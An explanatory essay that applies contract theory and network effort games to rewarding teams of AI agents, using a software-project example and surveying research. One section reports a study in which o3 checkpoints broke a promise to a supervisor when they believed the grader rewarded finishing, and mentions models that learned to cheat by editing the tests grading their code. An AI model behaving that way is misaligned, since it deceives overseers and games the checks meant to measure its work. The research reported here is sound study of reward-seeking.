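# How links between AI agents change the rewards a developer should set

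## What problem does a developer face when rewarding connected agents?

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how one party can use rewards to get another to act on its behalf. Much of it concerns moral hazard, which is the problem of motivating agents when others can see only the noisy results of their effort. The problem gets harder when several agents produce one result together, and harder still when links connect them, because a reward to one agent then changes what the others do. Economists developed most of the theory with employees, business partners and sales teams in mind, but a developer who runs several AI agents on one job faces a version of the same problem.

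Suppose a developer puts three AI agents on a software project. Agent 1 designs the program, agent 2 writes the code and agent 3 tests it. The developer learns only whether the customer accepts or rejects the program. A rejection could come from a vague design, careless code, inadequate testing or bad luck. The developer has to decide what to reward before the work starts.

Contract theorists call the developer the principal. An agent is any person or AI system that responds to rewards and whose choices affect the result. Effort is anything an agent can do more or less of that helps the developer but is a burden to the agent, such as another round of checks by the tester. Holmstrom (1979) traced moral hazard to private actions that change the probabilities of the outcomes. The software project fits that description because more checking makes acceptance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

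A developer can see what its AI agents do by storing every line they write, but moral hazard can remain even when actions are visible. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize that Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmstrom shared, explains that this happens when nobody can describe the right action in advance or prove afterwards which action the agent took. For example, a log may show that agent 3 ran forty tests, but not whether a diligent tester would have chosen those forty. Finding out could take as much work as doing the testing again.

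### Reward schemes and what they are worth

A reward scheme is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets each agent's reward based on observed results. The reward may be a payment or, for an AI agent, a score used in training. An individual reward depends on one agent's own result, and a team reward depends on the joint result. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, point out that only team rewards are possible when nobody can observe individual outputs. The developer could instead reward something countable, such as the number of tests agent 3 writes, but the agent might then write many tests that check very little. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a field experiment in Chinese factories where a bonus per piece raised output and lowered quality.

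The value of a reward scheme is the developer's expected gain, minus the rewards it pays, when agents respond to the scheme. Suppose acceptance is worth 900 to the developer, and the program has a 20% chance of acceptance if all three agents coast. Ordinary diligence by any one of them adds 20 percentage points and costs that agent 15. With no rewards, everyone coasts and the developer expects 180. If the developer promises each agent 100 on acceptance, diligence raises an agent's expected reward by 20, which is more than the 15 it costs. All three then work, and the chance of acceptance rises to 80%. The developer keeps 600 of the 900 if the customer accepts, so the scheme is worth 480. If the agents ignored the offer, the scheme would be worth 120, which is less than the 180 the developer expects with no rewards.

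The effect of a reward scheme depends on which results it pays for as well as how much it pays. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) works through a case with a single agent and a project that may turn out to be worth 0, 1 or 7. The agent can idle for free, which always yields 0. It can work moderately at a cost of 1, which yields 1 or 7 with equal odds, or work hard at a cost of 2, which yields 7 five times out of six and 1 otherwise. If the principal pays 1 when the project is worth 1 and 3 when it is worth 7, the agent works moderately and the principal nets 2 on average. The payment for a project worth 1 rewards the agent for holding back, and if the principal drops it, hard work becomes exactly as attractive as moderate work. On the usual assumption that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, the agent then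 works hard. The principal's expected payment rises from 2 to 2.5, but the project's expected worth rises from 4 to 6, so the principal nets 3.5.

### Free-riding in teams

An agent free-rides when it puts in less effort because it also benefits from the others' effort. This would happen in the software project if there were no developer and the three agents were partners who split the 900 equally. All three are already diligent, so the chance of acceptance is 80%. Each could also do a deeper round of work that costs 20 and adds 5 percentage points to that chance. That round would raise the team's expected payoff by 45 (5% of 900), a net gain of 25. But the agent doing it would receive only a third of the 45, or 15, and bear the full cost of 20, so it doesn't do the work. The other two make the same choice for the same reason, and the team passes up a net gain of 75.

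Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that if a team shares out exactly what it produces, no sharing rule leads every member to supply the efficient amount of effort. The problem therefore does not depend on the particular numbers or on splitting equally. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short version of the argument. An agent's effort is efficient when the cost of its last unit equals what that unit adds to the joint output. The agent will choose that amount only if it keeps everything the last unit adds. Each of the three agents would therefore have to keep 100% of any extra output, which is impossible because their shares can total only 100%.

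Border calls this a "Fake Proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, and a team might prefer a rule with a sudden jump. His full proof also covers rules with jumps. Because nobody knows who slacked, a shortfall has to cut every agent's reward by enough to deter that agent from slacking. With three similar agents, the cuts must total about three times the missing output. But a team that always divides up exactly what it produces can cut total rewards only by the missing amount.

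The solution is to stop dividing all of the output among the agents. In Border's example, each agent gets a fixed bonus, larger than the cost of its effort, if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. If one agent slacks, every agent loses its bonus, including the one that slacked. Someone outside the team can keep what is left after the bonuses, and Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal, who can run schemes that do not pay out everything the team produces. The developer of the software project is already in that position.

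This does not settle the matter, because in Border's model effort fixes output exactly, so a shortfall proves that somebody slacked, whereas customers can reject software for other reasons. In the example, the deeper round of work raises the chance of acceptance by only five percentage points. To cover its cost of 20, an agent would need a promise of at least 400 on acceptance, and three such promises come to 1,200 for a program worth 900. Fines for rejection would make the incentive cheaper, but Dütting and colleagues, like much of this literature, rule out negative payments. Rasmusen (1987) also noted in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally produce efficient effort from agents who dislike risk.

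### The network as a table

So far the three agents have affected one another only through the money they share. In a real project agent 2 builds on agent 1's design, and agent 3 tests what agent 2 wrote. A link is a connection through which one agent's effort, visible work, discoveries or learning updates reach another. Economists write the links down as a table of numbers, or matrix, in which the entry g_ij gives how strongly agent j affects agent i. For three agents in a line, with the coder in the middle, the table looks like this:

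| | from agent 1 (design) | from agent 2 (code) | from agent 3 (tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| effect on agent 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| effect on agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| effect on agent 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row lists the influences on one agent. The zeros in the corners mean that the designer and the tester do not affect each other directly, so any influence between them runs through the coder. An agent's centrality measures how far its influence reaches along direct and indirect paths. Entries can be numbers other than 0 or 1, including negative numbers. The two entries for a pair can also differ, since a design may shape the code heavily while the code has little effect on the designer.

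Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2026), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, build such a table into the joint result. In their leading example the team's performance is the sum of what each agent adds alone and what each linked pair adds together. For the line of three this gives

Y = k₁a₁ + k₂a₂ + k₃a₃ + g₁₂a₁a₂ + g₂₃a₂a₃

where a is an agent's effort, k is its productivity when working alone, and each link is equally strong in both directions. Higher performance makes success likelier, and the principal can reward only success or failure. Set every k and every effort to 1 and both links to 0.5. One more unit of effort from the coder then adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 to performance, while one more from the designer or the tester adds 1.5. If the designer stops working altogether, the coder's next unit adds only 1.5, although the coder's skill and promised reward are just what they were. A spillover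 is this effect of one agent's effort on another agent's gain from effort.

The sign of the entry matters because it distinguishes complements from substitutes. Two agents' efforts are complements if more effort from one makes the other's effort more worthwhile, and substitutes if it makes the other's effort less worthwhile. Fleckinger and colleagues use the example of two retailers who sell for the same manufacturer. If one sells its printers and the other its ink, promoting the printers gives the ink seller more potential customers to pursue, so their efforts are complements. If both sell the same printer, each sale by one leaves fewer buyers for the other, so their efforts are substitutes.

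One AI agent's careful design and another's careful coding are complements, since good code written to a bad design is mostly wasted. The efforts of two agents hunting for the same bug are substitutes. Some pairs, such as coding and testing, are hard to classify in advance. Careful code leaves the tester fewer faults to find, which makes testing less worthwhile, but if the code is hopeless, no amount of testing will get the program accepted.

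Dasaratha and colleagues imagine a principal who adjusts the contract of one team member, Bob, so that he works harder. Teammates whose efforts complement Bob's now have reason to work harder too, and those whose efforts substitute for his have reason to free-ride, even though their own contracts haven't changed. A developer who raises the designer's reward should therefore expect the coder's behaviour to change too, and the sign of the link between them determines whether that change helps.

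### What a link can carry

The formula above covers links that transmit the effects of effort. AI agents can also exchange other things, and there are four cases to distinguish.

- Effort spillovers: a clear design makes the coder's work pay off more. A reward to the designer also moves the coder, so the right reward for the designer may differ from what its own contribution would suggest.
- Sight of another's work: the tester can read the code, and judge how much care went into it, before deciding how hard to test. Agents who can see and react to one another's effort may give each other reasons to work, which changes how much the developer has to supply.
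- Discoveries: the coder finds that a software library has a fault and tells the others. Everyone can use the finding once one agent has borne the cost of the search, so the developer may need to reward searching and telling as well as finishing.
- Learning updates: agents may exchange gradients (the corrections that training computes for a model's parameters), weights (the parameters themselves) or experience (records of past attempts to train on). A reward aimed at one agent can then alter how another behaves on later projects, even if the second agent never earned or saw that reward.

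Two agents can be connected in several of these ways at once. If the coder and the tester are copies of the same model, they may read each other's files during the project and share every training update afterwards.

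## In what sense do AI agents exert effort and respond to rewards?

When the agents are AI systems, "reward" can mean two things. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that scores a model's attempt at a task, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model doesn't have to want the score or know that it exists. A reward can also be a payment or score that someone promises to an agent whose training is over. Because the agent's weights no longer change, the promise affects its behaviour only if the agent already pursues what is promised.

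If the developer trains the tester in the software project with a higher score each time it catches a planted fault, the tester will come to test more thoroughly, whether or not anyone mentions scores to it. If the developer tells a model that is already trained that it will earn 100 points when the customer accepts the program, the model may or may not act differently. Economists rarely have to worry about whether a promised payment will motivate people, because money buys things that people already want.

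When real money is paid, it usually goes to the firm that runs the model. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that a firm paid by the token (the small unit of text that models read and write) can save money by secretly running a cheaper model. Contract theory applies to such a firm with little change, because the firm has costs, wants profit and can turn down a bad offer. Applying it to the agents themselves takes more care.

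### Effort and its cost

An AI agent's most obvious form of effort is computation. Using more tokens lets it do more checking. The agent doesn't get tired and somebody else pays for the tokens, so it has no reason to use fewer unless its objective includes their cost. Developers can include it through a length penalty, which subtracts a little from the training score for every token. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a check that takes 1,000 tokens raises the net score only if it adds more than 0.1 to the expected score.

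Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, build a contract on this idea. Their agent secretly chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend. It receives a share α of the quality of the answers and pays c for each token. Accuracy rises quickly with the first useful tokens and then levels off:

q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here x is the number of tokens, M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how fast accuracy approaches M. The agent stops when its share of the accuracy that one more token would add, αMke^(−kx), falls to c. An agent with a larger share therefore uses more tokens, and if the share is large enough, a better, more expensive model also becomes worth using.

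Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to two small Llama models on a set of mathematics problems. According to the curves, an agent that receives 14% of the value uses the smaller model and gets about 43% of the answers right, which leaves the principal with 37 points of accuracy. At a share of 37%, the agent switches to the larger model and gets about 70% right, which leaves the principal with 45 points. The more generous contract is therefore better for both sides.

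Sreenivas and Larson also let a simple learning program play the agent. After 2,000 rounds, it switched models at a share of 41%, close to the predicted 37%. A learning principal that chose among 21 possible shares also ended near the predicted best one. But they set the token prices themselves and put them directly into the learner's objective. The result is therefore good evidence that the theory predicts how an agent with a built-in cost behaves, but it is not evidence that language models dislike spending tokens.

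An agent's effort can be hidden from another AI system as well as from a person. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, note that a supervising agent can process only a limited amount of text at once and cannot inspect the parameters behind a sub-agent's reasoning.

### Risk, refusal and the price of a reward

Many economic models assume that agents dislike risk, so an agent whose pay depends partly on luck wants higher average pay in return. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average score and does not penalise variation around it. Luck still makes it harder to tell which behaviour earned the better score. If luck doubles the spread of scores, the developer needs four times as many attempts to estimate an average equally well.

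That is only an analogy to risk aversion, and it fails when rewards are scaled up. A worker whose bonus grows tenfold faces a much riskier income. But if a developer multiplies every training score by ten, the useful signal and the noise grow by the same factor, so good behaviour is no harder to tell from bad.

The right to refuse has no close counterpart in AI agents either. In the basic model that Dütting and colleagues describe, the agent can always opt out without penalty, but an AI model in training cannot. A deployed AI model may decline a task, for instance because it was trained to refuse harmful requests, but not normally because the pay is too low.

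Finally, economists assume that rewards cost the principal something. Reward shaping means adjusting agents' scores to steer their learning. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) criticises work on reward shaping for ignoring the cost of these adjustments and assuming control over every agent's training. A developer that trains its own agents does have that control, and a higher score costs it nothing.

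In the software project, the smallest promise that makes diligence worthwhile for each agent is the cost of diligence divided by what it adds to the chance of acceptance, or 15 ÷ 0.2 = 75. With three such promises, the developer expects 80% of (900 − 225), or 540. If the developer has instead trained the agents to be diligent, and the 15 is a computing bill that it pays itself, it expects 720 − 45 = 675, leaving aside the cost of training. The difference of 135 is what paid agents would have kept beyond their costs.

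### A reward model as a contract

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study what limits a developer's use of rewards, even if scores cost no money. Developers often score outputs with a reward model, a program that learns from people's preferences to predict how much they will like a response. They also penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, since a model that moves too far can start to write high-scoring nonsense. This is one form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

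The adjusted model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues use the example of a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If β is 1 and the developer uses those values as the rewards, the neutral answer's probability rises only to 23%, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the developer exaggerates the gap by using rewards of 0 and 3, the neutral answer's probability rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

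Wang and colleagues prove that when rewards must lie between zero and a cap, the best scheme gives the maximum reward to every response above a certain quality and nothing to those below it. The cut-off equals the average quality of the adjusted model's responses under this scheme. In the example, rewards of 0 and 3 are the best possible under a cap of 3. Similarly, the principal in the single-agent contract did better by no longer paying for a mediocre project.

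They call their model conceptually related to contract design, though they don't use that field's tools. The penalty for leaving the original behaviour acts much like the cost of effort, because the reward has to outweigh it before the agent's behaviour changes. The cap replaces the principal's budget, and is needed because a score is an imperfect measure of what people want and a very high reward pushes the agent to exploit the imperfections.

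In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare a training reward to an incomplete contract, one that cannot cover every situation in advance. They write that even if an AI agent is good at pursuing goals, we cannot be sure which goals it is pursuing.

### Do trained models pursue the score itself?

Training a model on scores may produce one that cares about scores. Such a model would try to work out what its grader, the automated process that scores it, rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, nobody can tell this model from one that simply does the intended work.

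In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

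They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader favored finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader favored honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The difference in beliefs about the grader therefore changed the rate of promise-breaking by 78 percentage points in the late version and 16 in the early one.

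The pattern was similar for harmless choices, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. The grader's average influence across 14 coding tests grew during training, while the balance between users, company leaders and EU law changed little. The team also tested models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded their code. One model, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Another, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

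The evidence on how reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The invented documents may also have changed more than the beliefs they targeted. Still, because the early and late versions went through the same procedure, the difference between them is hard to explain without some growth in reward-seeking.

For a developer, this makes the distinction between a training score and a promised reward less clear. A reward-seeking model may respond to an offer after training ends because it expects somebody to score the result. But it responds to the reward scheme it believes is in force. If it thinks the real grader checks only whether the program runs, a promised bonus for careful design may have little effect.

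### How language models respond to stated payoffs

Economic games test more directly whether a promise changes behaviour. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a language model played 15 rounds of a public goods game without exchanging messages. In each round, every player received 20 points and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. If all seven shared one pool, each point a player contributed produced 1.6 points for the group but returned 0.23 to that player. Players could also join a group whose members could spend points to reward or punish one another. The prompts gave the models no goal.

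A model counted as free-riding when it contributed five points or fewer. The early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, which work through a problem at length before they answer, free-rode 69% and 51% of the time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 never free-rode. Despite its free-riding, o1-mini earned fewer points than GPT-4o, averaging about 40 a round compared with 48. Reasoning did not always lead to free-riding, since o3-mini never free-rode at its medium reasoning setting.

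*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated too much and paid limited attention to incentives across several standard games, while o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. GPT-4o's cooperation therefore doesn't prove that it was generous. A model that ignores payoffs won't free-ride, but it also won't respond to a bonus.

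Instructions also complicate the evidence. The rules of the games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) end with "Your goal is to maximize your final payout," so a model that free-rides may just be doing as it was told. Payoffs also compete with other considerations. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) set payoffs against ethical duties and found that no model behaved morally throughout.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides the most precise test. The model can either answer an easy question for a sure 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to look up a hidden danger that threatens its partner. If it looks up the danger, the team succeeds and earns 1 in total, of which the model receives a stated share. Malenfant scripts the partner's moves so that nothing else affects the choice. A model that maximises its own payoff should look up the danger only if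 its share exceeds 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, for example, it needs a share above 45%.

Malenfant put 3,015 such decisions to each model, with nine different fees. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched almost exactly where the theory predicts, with an average error of 0.013. The average error was 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, had no switching point to measure because it nearly always paid the fee. It paid in 97.9% of the choices where paying left it worse off, and Opus paid in 46.3%. Both models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in some of their explanations they put the partner's safety ahead of their own loss.

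A developer who adjusted these shares could steer GPT-5.6 Sol very accurately but would barely affect Fable 5. An agent's response also depends on the setting. When Fable 5 played the full game with a live partner, it looked up the danger 56% of the time when looking was free, but only 6% of the time when there was a fee of 0.15.

### A principal that learns what to pay

In all these experiments with stated payoffs, a researcher chose the payoffs in advance. In principal-agent reinforcement learning, a program called the principal learns what to pay while the agents learn how to respond. At each step of a job in Ivanov and colleagues' version, the principal observes the situation and offers a non-negative payment for each possible outcome. The agent sees the offer and chooses an action, but the principal sees only the outcome, which also affects the situation they face next.

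In their small example, the agent can choose a free action that gives a good outcome 10% of the time, or one that costs it 0.8 and gives a good outcome 90% of the time. A good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If the principal pays the agent 1 for each good outcome, the costly action raises the agent's expected pay by 0.8, just enough to cover its cost. The principal then nets 0.5 per step, compared with 0.16 if it pays nothing.

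In longer jobs the best payment also depends on what the agent expects to earn later. The method deals with this by training the two sides in turn:

1. Hold the payments fixed, starting from zero, and train the agent to do as well as it can under them.
2. Hold the agent's way of responding fixed. For each situation, train the principal to pick the action most worth inducing and find the cheapest payments that induce it.
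3. Repeat until the payments stop changing.

Ivanov and colleagues prove that, for a job of T steps, this process takes at most T + 1 rounds to reach a point where neither side can do better, whatever situation they start from. The payments for the last step settle first, because nothing comes after it. Then the payments for the step before it settle, and so on back to the first step.

They then tried the method on two agents in the Coin Game. A red and a blue agent move around a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps and collect coins. Each earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. When an agent takes the other's coin, the pair earns 0.8 less than if the other had collected it, but agents that learn selfishly do it anyway. The principal aims to raise the agents' total earnings with the smallest possible payments. It recommends a move to each agent and tries to set payments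 that make the move worthwhile whatever the other agent does.

The agents' total earnings reached the level of full cooperation, and the payments came to just over 30% of that total. The result held when new agents learned from scratch under the principal's payments, and they followed its recommendations in 80% to 90% of situations. Ivanov and colleagues also tried paying out the same budget as a flat percentage of total earnings, which did much worse because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

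We learn less about moral hazard from the Coin Game than from the single-agent theory, because in the two-agent version the principal sees what both agents do. The payments, which the principal has to fund, also work because they are part of the score that the agents' training maximises, and that reason doesn't apply to a finished language model.

More recent work relaxes other assumptions. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) covers principals and agents that all learn as they interact repeatedly. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal and the agent disagree about the results of the agent's actions, and the principal must work out what the agent believes before it can set suitable payments.

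### Which economic results depend on assumptions that fail

Holmstrom's result about teams is the one that most clearly fails to carry over to AI agents, because it depends on shares that can total only 100%, and training scores have no such limit. The developer can score each of the three software agents on the full 900. The deeper round of work that the partners passed up would then add 45 to an agent's expected score, more than the penalty of 20 for the computing it uses. Small shares therefore no longer give the agents a reason to free-ride. The developer still has a credit assignment problem, since each agent's score also depends on luck and on the other two agents' work.

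Results about the cheapest way to motivate a team apply only if rewards cost the developer something, and results about compensating agents for risk apply only if the agents dislike risk. Both still apply when the developer pays outside firms. If it trains its own agents, it can leave the payments out of its calculations, but it has to include the cost of computing and the danger that the agents exploit the score.

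A clear design makes careful coding more productive, whether the coder is an employee, a firm or a model in training. For the economics of spillovers to apply, the coder only has to earn a higher reward for more productive work and adjust its behaviour to earn more. Training makes a model adjust in this way, at least roughly. When the reward is promised instead, the developer has to test whether the agent responds to it, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol understood the same payoffs equally well but acted on them very differently.

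## How do links change behaviour when rewards stay the same?

If agents adjust their effort to what it earns them, links affect their behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. When a better design leads the coder to put in more effort, that effort helps the designer and the tester. They may then work harder too, which in turn affects the coder's effort. Economists analyse such feedback with a network game, in which each agent chooses its effort and its best choice depends on what linked agents choose.

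### The network effort game

Claveria-Mayol, Milán and Oviedo-Dávila (2025), in *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace*, use a simple version. Agent i earns a reward rate αᵢ for each unit of its effort eᵢ. Effort costs the agent ½eᵢ², so each unit costs more than the one before. Linked agents can lower that cost, by an amount that depends on the entries gᵢⱼ in the network table and on a number λ that sets the overall strength of the links. The agent's payoff is

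αᵢeᵢ − ½eᵢ² + λeᵢ(gᵢ₁e₁ + gᵢ₂e₂ + …)

At effort eᵢ, a little more effort costs eᵢ per unit. It brings in the reward rate plus λ times the weighted effort of the agents who affect agent i. The agent does best to keep working until the two are equal:

eᵢ = αᵢ + λ(gᵢ₁e₁ + gᵢ₂e₂ + …)

Efforts are complements if λ is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

In the line of designer, coder and tester, suppose every reward rate is 1 and λ is 0.3. The designer's and tester's best efforts are then both 1 + 0.3e₂, and the coder's is 1 + 0.3(e₁ + e₃). Substituting the designer's and tester's efforts into the coder's equation gives e₂ = 1.6 + 0.18e₂, so the coder's effort is 1.6 ÷ 0.82, or 1.95. The other two each supply 1.59. Without links, all three would supply 1.

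These efforts form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent could do better by changing its own effort alone. For a network of any size, the equilibrium is

e = (I − λG)⁻¹α

where e and α list all the efforts and reward rates, G is the network table, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

### Counting paths

The inverse in this formula is easier to understand as a sum:

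(I − λG)⁻¹ = I + λG + λ²G² + λ³G³ + …

Suppose the three agents start at an effort of 1, as if they had no links, and then adjust to one another in rounds. In the first round, each agent responds to its direct neighbours. In the second, it also responds to its neighbours' responses. Each round adds the next term of the sum.

| Rounds of adjustment | Designer and tester | Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
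| 1 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.89 |
| No limit | 1.59 | 1.95 |

The term λ²G² covers paths of length two, such as designer to coder to tester, and λ³G³ covers paths of length three. Paths can double back, so designer to coder to designer also counts. The coder has two paths of length one and the designer has one, so the coder moves ahead of the designer in the first round.

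An agent's Bonacich centrality is the weighted sum of all paths that start from it, where a path of length k has weight λᵏ. The sociologist Phillip Bonacich proposed the measure in 1987. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, proved that when agents have equal reward rates, their equilibrium efforts are proportional to their centralities. In the example, the coder's centrality is 1.95, the same as its effort. If reward rates differ, each path's weight is also multiplied by the reward rate of the agent at its far end.

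The inverse also shows how a change in one agent's reward affects every agent's effort. If the developer raises the designer's reward rate by 0.1, the designer's effort rises by 0.111, the coder's by 0.037 and the tester's by 0.011. The tester has no direct link to the designer, so its effort rises only because the coder's does.

When links run one way, the agent who works hardest may have no influence on the others. Claveria Mayol (2024), in *Moral Hazard with Network Effects*, describes a line of three agents in which the middle agent affects the other two but they don't affect it. With λ at 0.3 and reward rates of 1, the middle agent supplies 1 unit of effort and the others supply 1.3 units each. Raising the middle agent's reward rate by 0.1 adds 0.16 to total effort, while the same raise for either of the others adds only 0.1. Bonacich centrality, as defined here, counts the paths of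 influence that lead to an agent. To find how far an agent's own influence extends, the developer has to count the paths that lead away from it. The two counts agree only when links are equally strong both ways, as in the software project.

Even with two-way links, the agent that supplies the most effort is not always the one whose removal would reduce total effort most. Ballester and colleagues describe two groups of five agents, with everyone in a group linked, and an eleventh agent that bridges the groups. With λ at 0.2 and reward rates of 1, the bridge supplies 8.3 units of effort and each of its direct contacts supplies 9.2. But removing the bridge cuts total effort from 91.7 to 50, while removing one of the contacts cuts it to 51.3. With λ at 0.1, long paths matter less, and removing a contact reduces total effort more than removing the bridge does.

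### When feedback has no limit

The sum over paths converges only if longer paths contribute less and less. The number of paths grows with their length, so λ must be small enough to outweigh that growth. The sum converges exactly when the largest eigenvalue of λG is below 1. For long paths, each extra step multiplies their total contribution by roughly this eigenvalue.

For the line of three, the largest eigenvalue of G is √2, so λ must be below about 0.707 for an equilibrium to exist. The coder's effort is 7.9 when λ is 0.6 and 120 when λ is 0.7. If λ is 0.8, an increase in the coder's effort leads both neighbours to work harder, which in turn raises the coder's effort by 1.28 times the original increase. Effort then grows without limit as the agents adjust to one another, so there is no equilibrium.

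Real agents would stop somewhere, perhaps at a deadline or a token limit, but the model doesn't include such limits, so it can't be used to predict where. The condition is still a useful warning, because close to the threshold a small error in estimating λ produces a very large error in predicted effort. The threshold is also lower in denser networks. A λ of 0.3 is below the threshold for three agents in a line, but above it for five agents who are all linked to one another, because each has four neighbours and 4 × 0.3 is more than 1.

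### When links are negative

Suppose the three agents are instead searching a program for bugs. The middle agent's part overlaps with each of the other two parts, which don't overlap with each other, so neighbours' efforts are substitutes. In this example, λ is −0.3 and the reward rates stay at 1.

The outer agents now supply 1 − 0.3e₂ each, and the middle agent supplies 1 − 0.3(e₁ + e₃). The solution is 0.85 for each outer agent and 0.49 for the middle one. The middle position made the coder the most active agent under complements, but here it makes the middle agent the least active. A developer comparing activity logs might think the middle agent was lazy or badly trained, although it has the same costs and reward rate as the others.

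With a negative λ, paths of odd length reduce effort and paths of even length raise it. If the developer raises one outer agent's reward rate by 0.1, that agent's effort rises by 0.111 and the middle agent's falls by 0.037. The other outer agent's effort then rises by 0.011, because the middle agent has left it more to find.

Ballester and colleagues can handle this case with the same theorem. They treat rivalry as equal across all pairs, then link the pairs that suffer less from it than the worst-affected pairs. Among the bug hunters, only the two outer agents do not compete with each other, so the new network has one link, between them, and the middle agent has none. Each outer agent has 1.75 times the middle agent's centrality in that network and makes 1.75 times the effort.

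At a λ of −0.5, the middle agent's effort reaches zero. If the links become more negative, the original formula gives the middle agent a negative effort, which is impossible. Instead, it stays idle and the outer two work as if they were alone.

### Evidence from people at work

It is hard to guess from the work alone whether a workplace has positive or negative links. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2006) studied 370 supermarket cashiers, who seemed to have good reason to free-ride. The chain paid them by the hour, and because customers join the shortest line, a slow cashier leaves more customers for the others.

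Mas and Moretti used scanner records from six stores over two years to measure how many items each cashier scanned per second. They first estimated each cashier's usual speed, then tested whether cashiers sped up or slowed down from one ten-minute period to the next as faster or slower colleagues started and finished their shifts. When colleagues' average usual speed was 10% higher, a cashier worked 1.7% faster.

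This pattern probably didn't arise from managers calling in fast cashiers just before a rush. The stores fixed shifts two weeks ahead, largely according to the cashiers' own preferences, and fast cashiers were no more likely than slow ones to start when demand was rising. The colleagues who would be present ten minutes later also had no effect on a cashier's current speed.

The layout of the stores helped to explain the effect, because each cashier faced some registers and had their back to others. Fast colleagues raised a cashier's speed only if they stood behind and could see the cashier working. Adding any colleague behind, fast or slow, raised speed by about 4%, while adding one in front lowered it by about 3%. The same newcomer could make one cashier work harder and let another slack. Mas and Moretti concluded that the cashiers were responding to social pressure. If good examples had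 inspired them, the colleagues they could see would have mattered more.

*Input Allocation, Workforce Management and Productivity Spillovers* (Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco, 2015) found the opposite effect at an egg farm in Peru. Each worker looked after a separate batch of around 10,000 hens, in a shed that held up to four batches. Hens lay most at about 40 weeks old, so a worker's output rose and fell with the age of the hens. This let the researchers study changes in neighbours' output that weren't caused by anyone's effort.

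When neighbours collected 500 more eggs a day on average, a worker with the same number of hens collected 150 fewer. The share of good eggs fell too. Workers in the next shed and non-neighbouring workers in the same shed had no such effect. The response of −0.3 happens to match the λ in the bug-hunting example, although the study measured responses to neighbours' output, not their effort.

Nothing in the production process linked these workers. Amodio and Martinez-Carrasco traced the effect to the way managers decided whom to dismiss. Employment ended for 26 of roughly 100 workers in nine months, and workers with productive neighbours were more likely to keep their jobs, so a good neighbour made a worker's own effort less necessary. The records don't separate dismissals from resignations, which weakens this part of the case. But the effect disappeared among workers whose hens were productive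 enough to give them a good chance of a bonus per box of eggs, as expected if weak incentives were the cause. It also disappeared among workers who had a friend next to them. A reward scheme can therefore create negative links between agents that are otherwise unconnected. A developer who replaces AI agents according to their group's results could create such links too.

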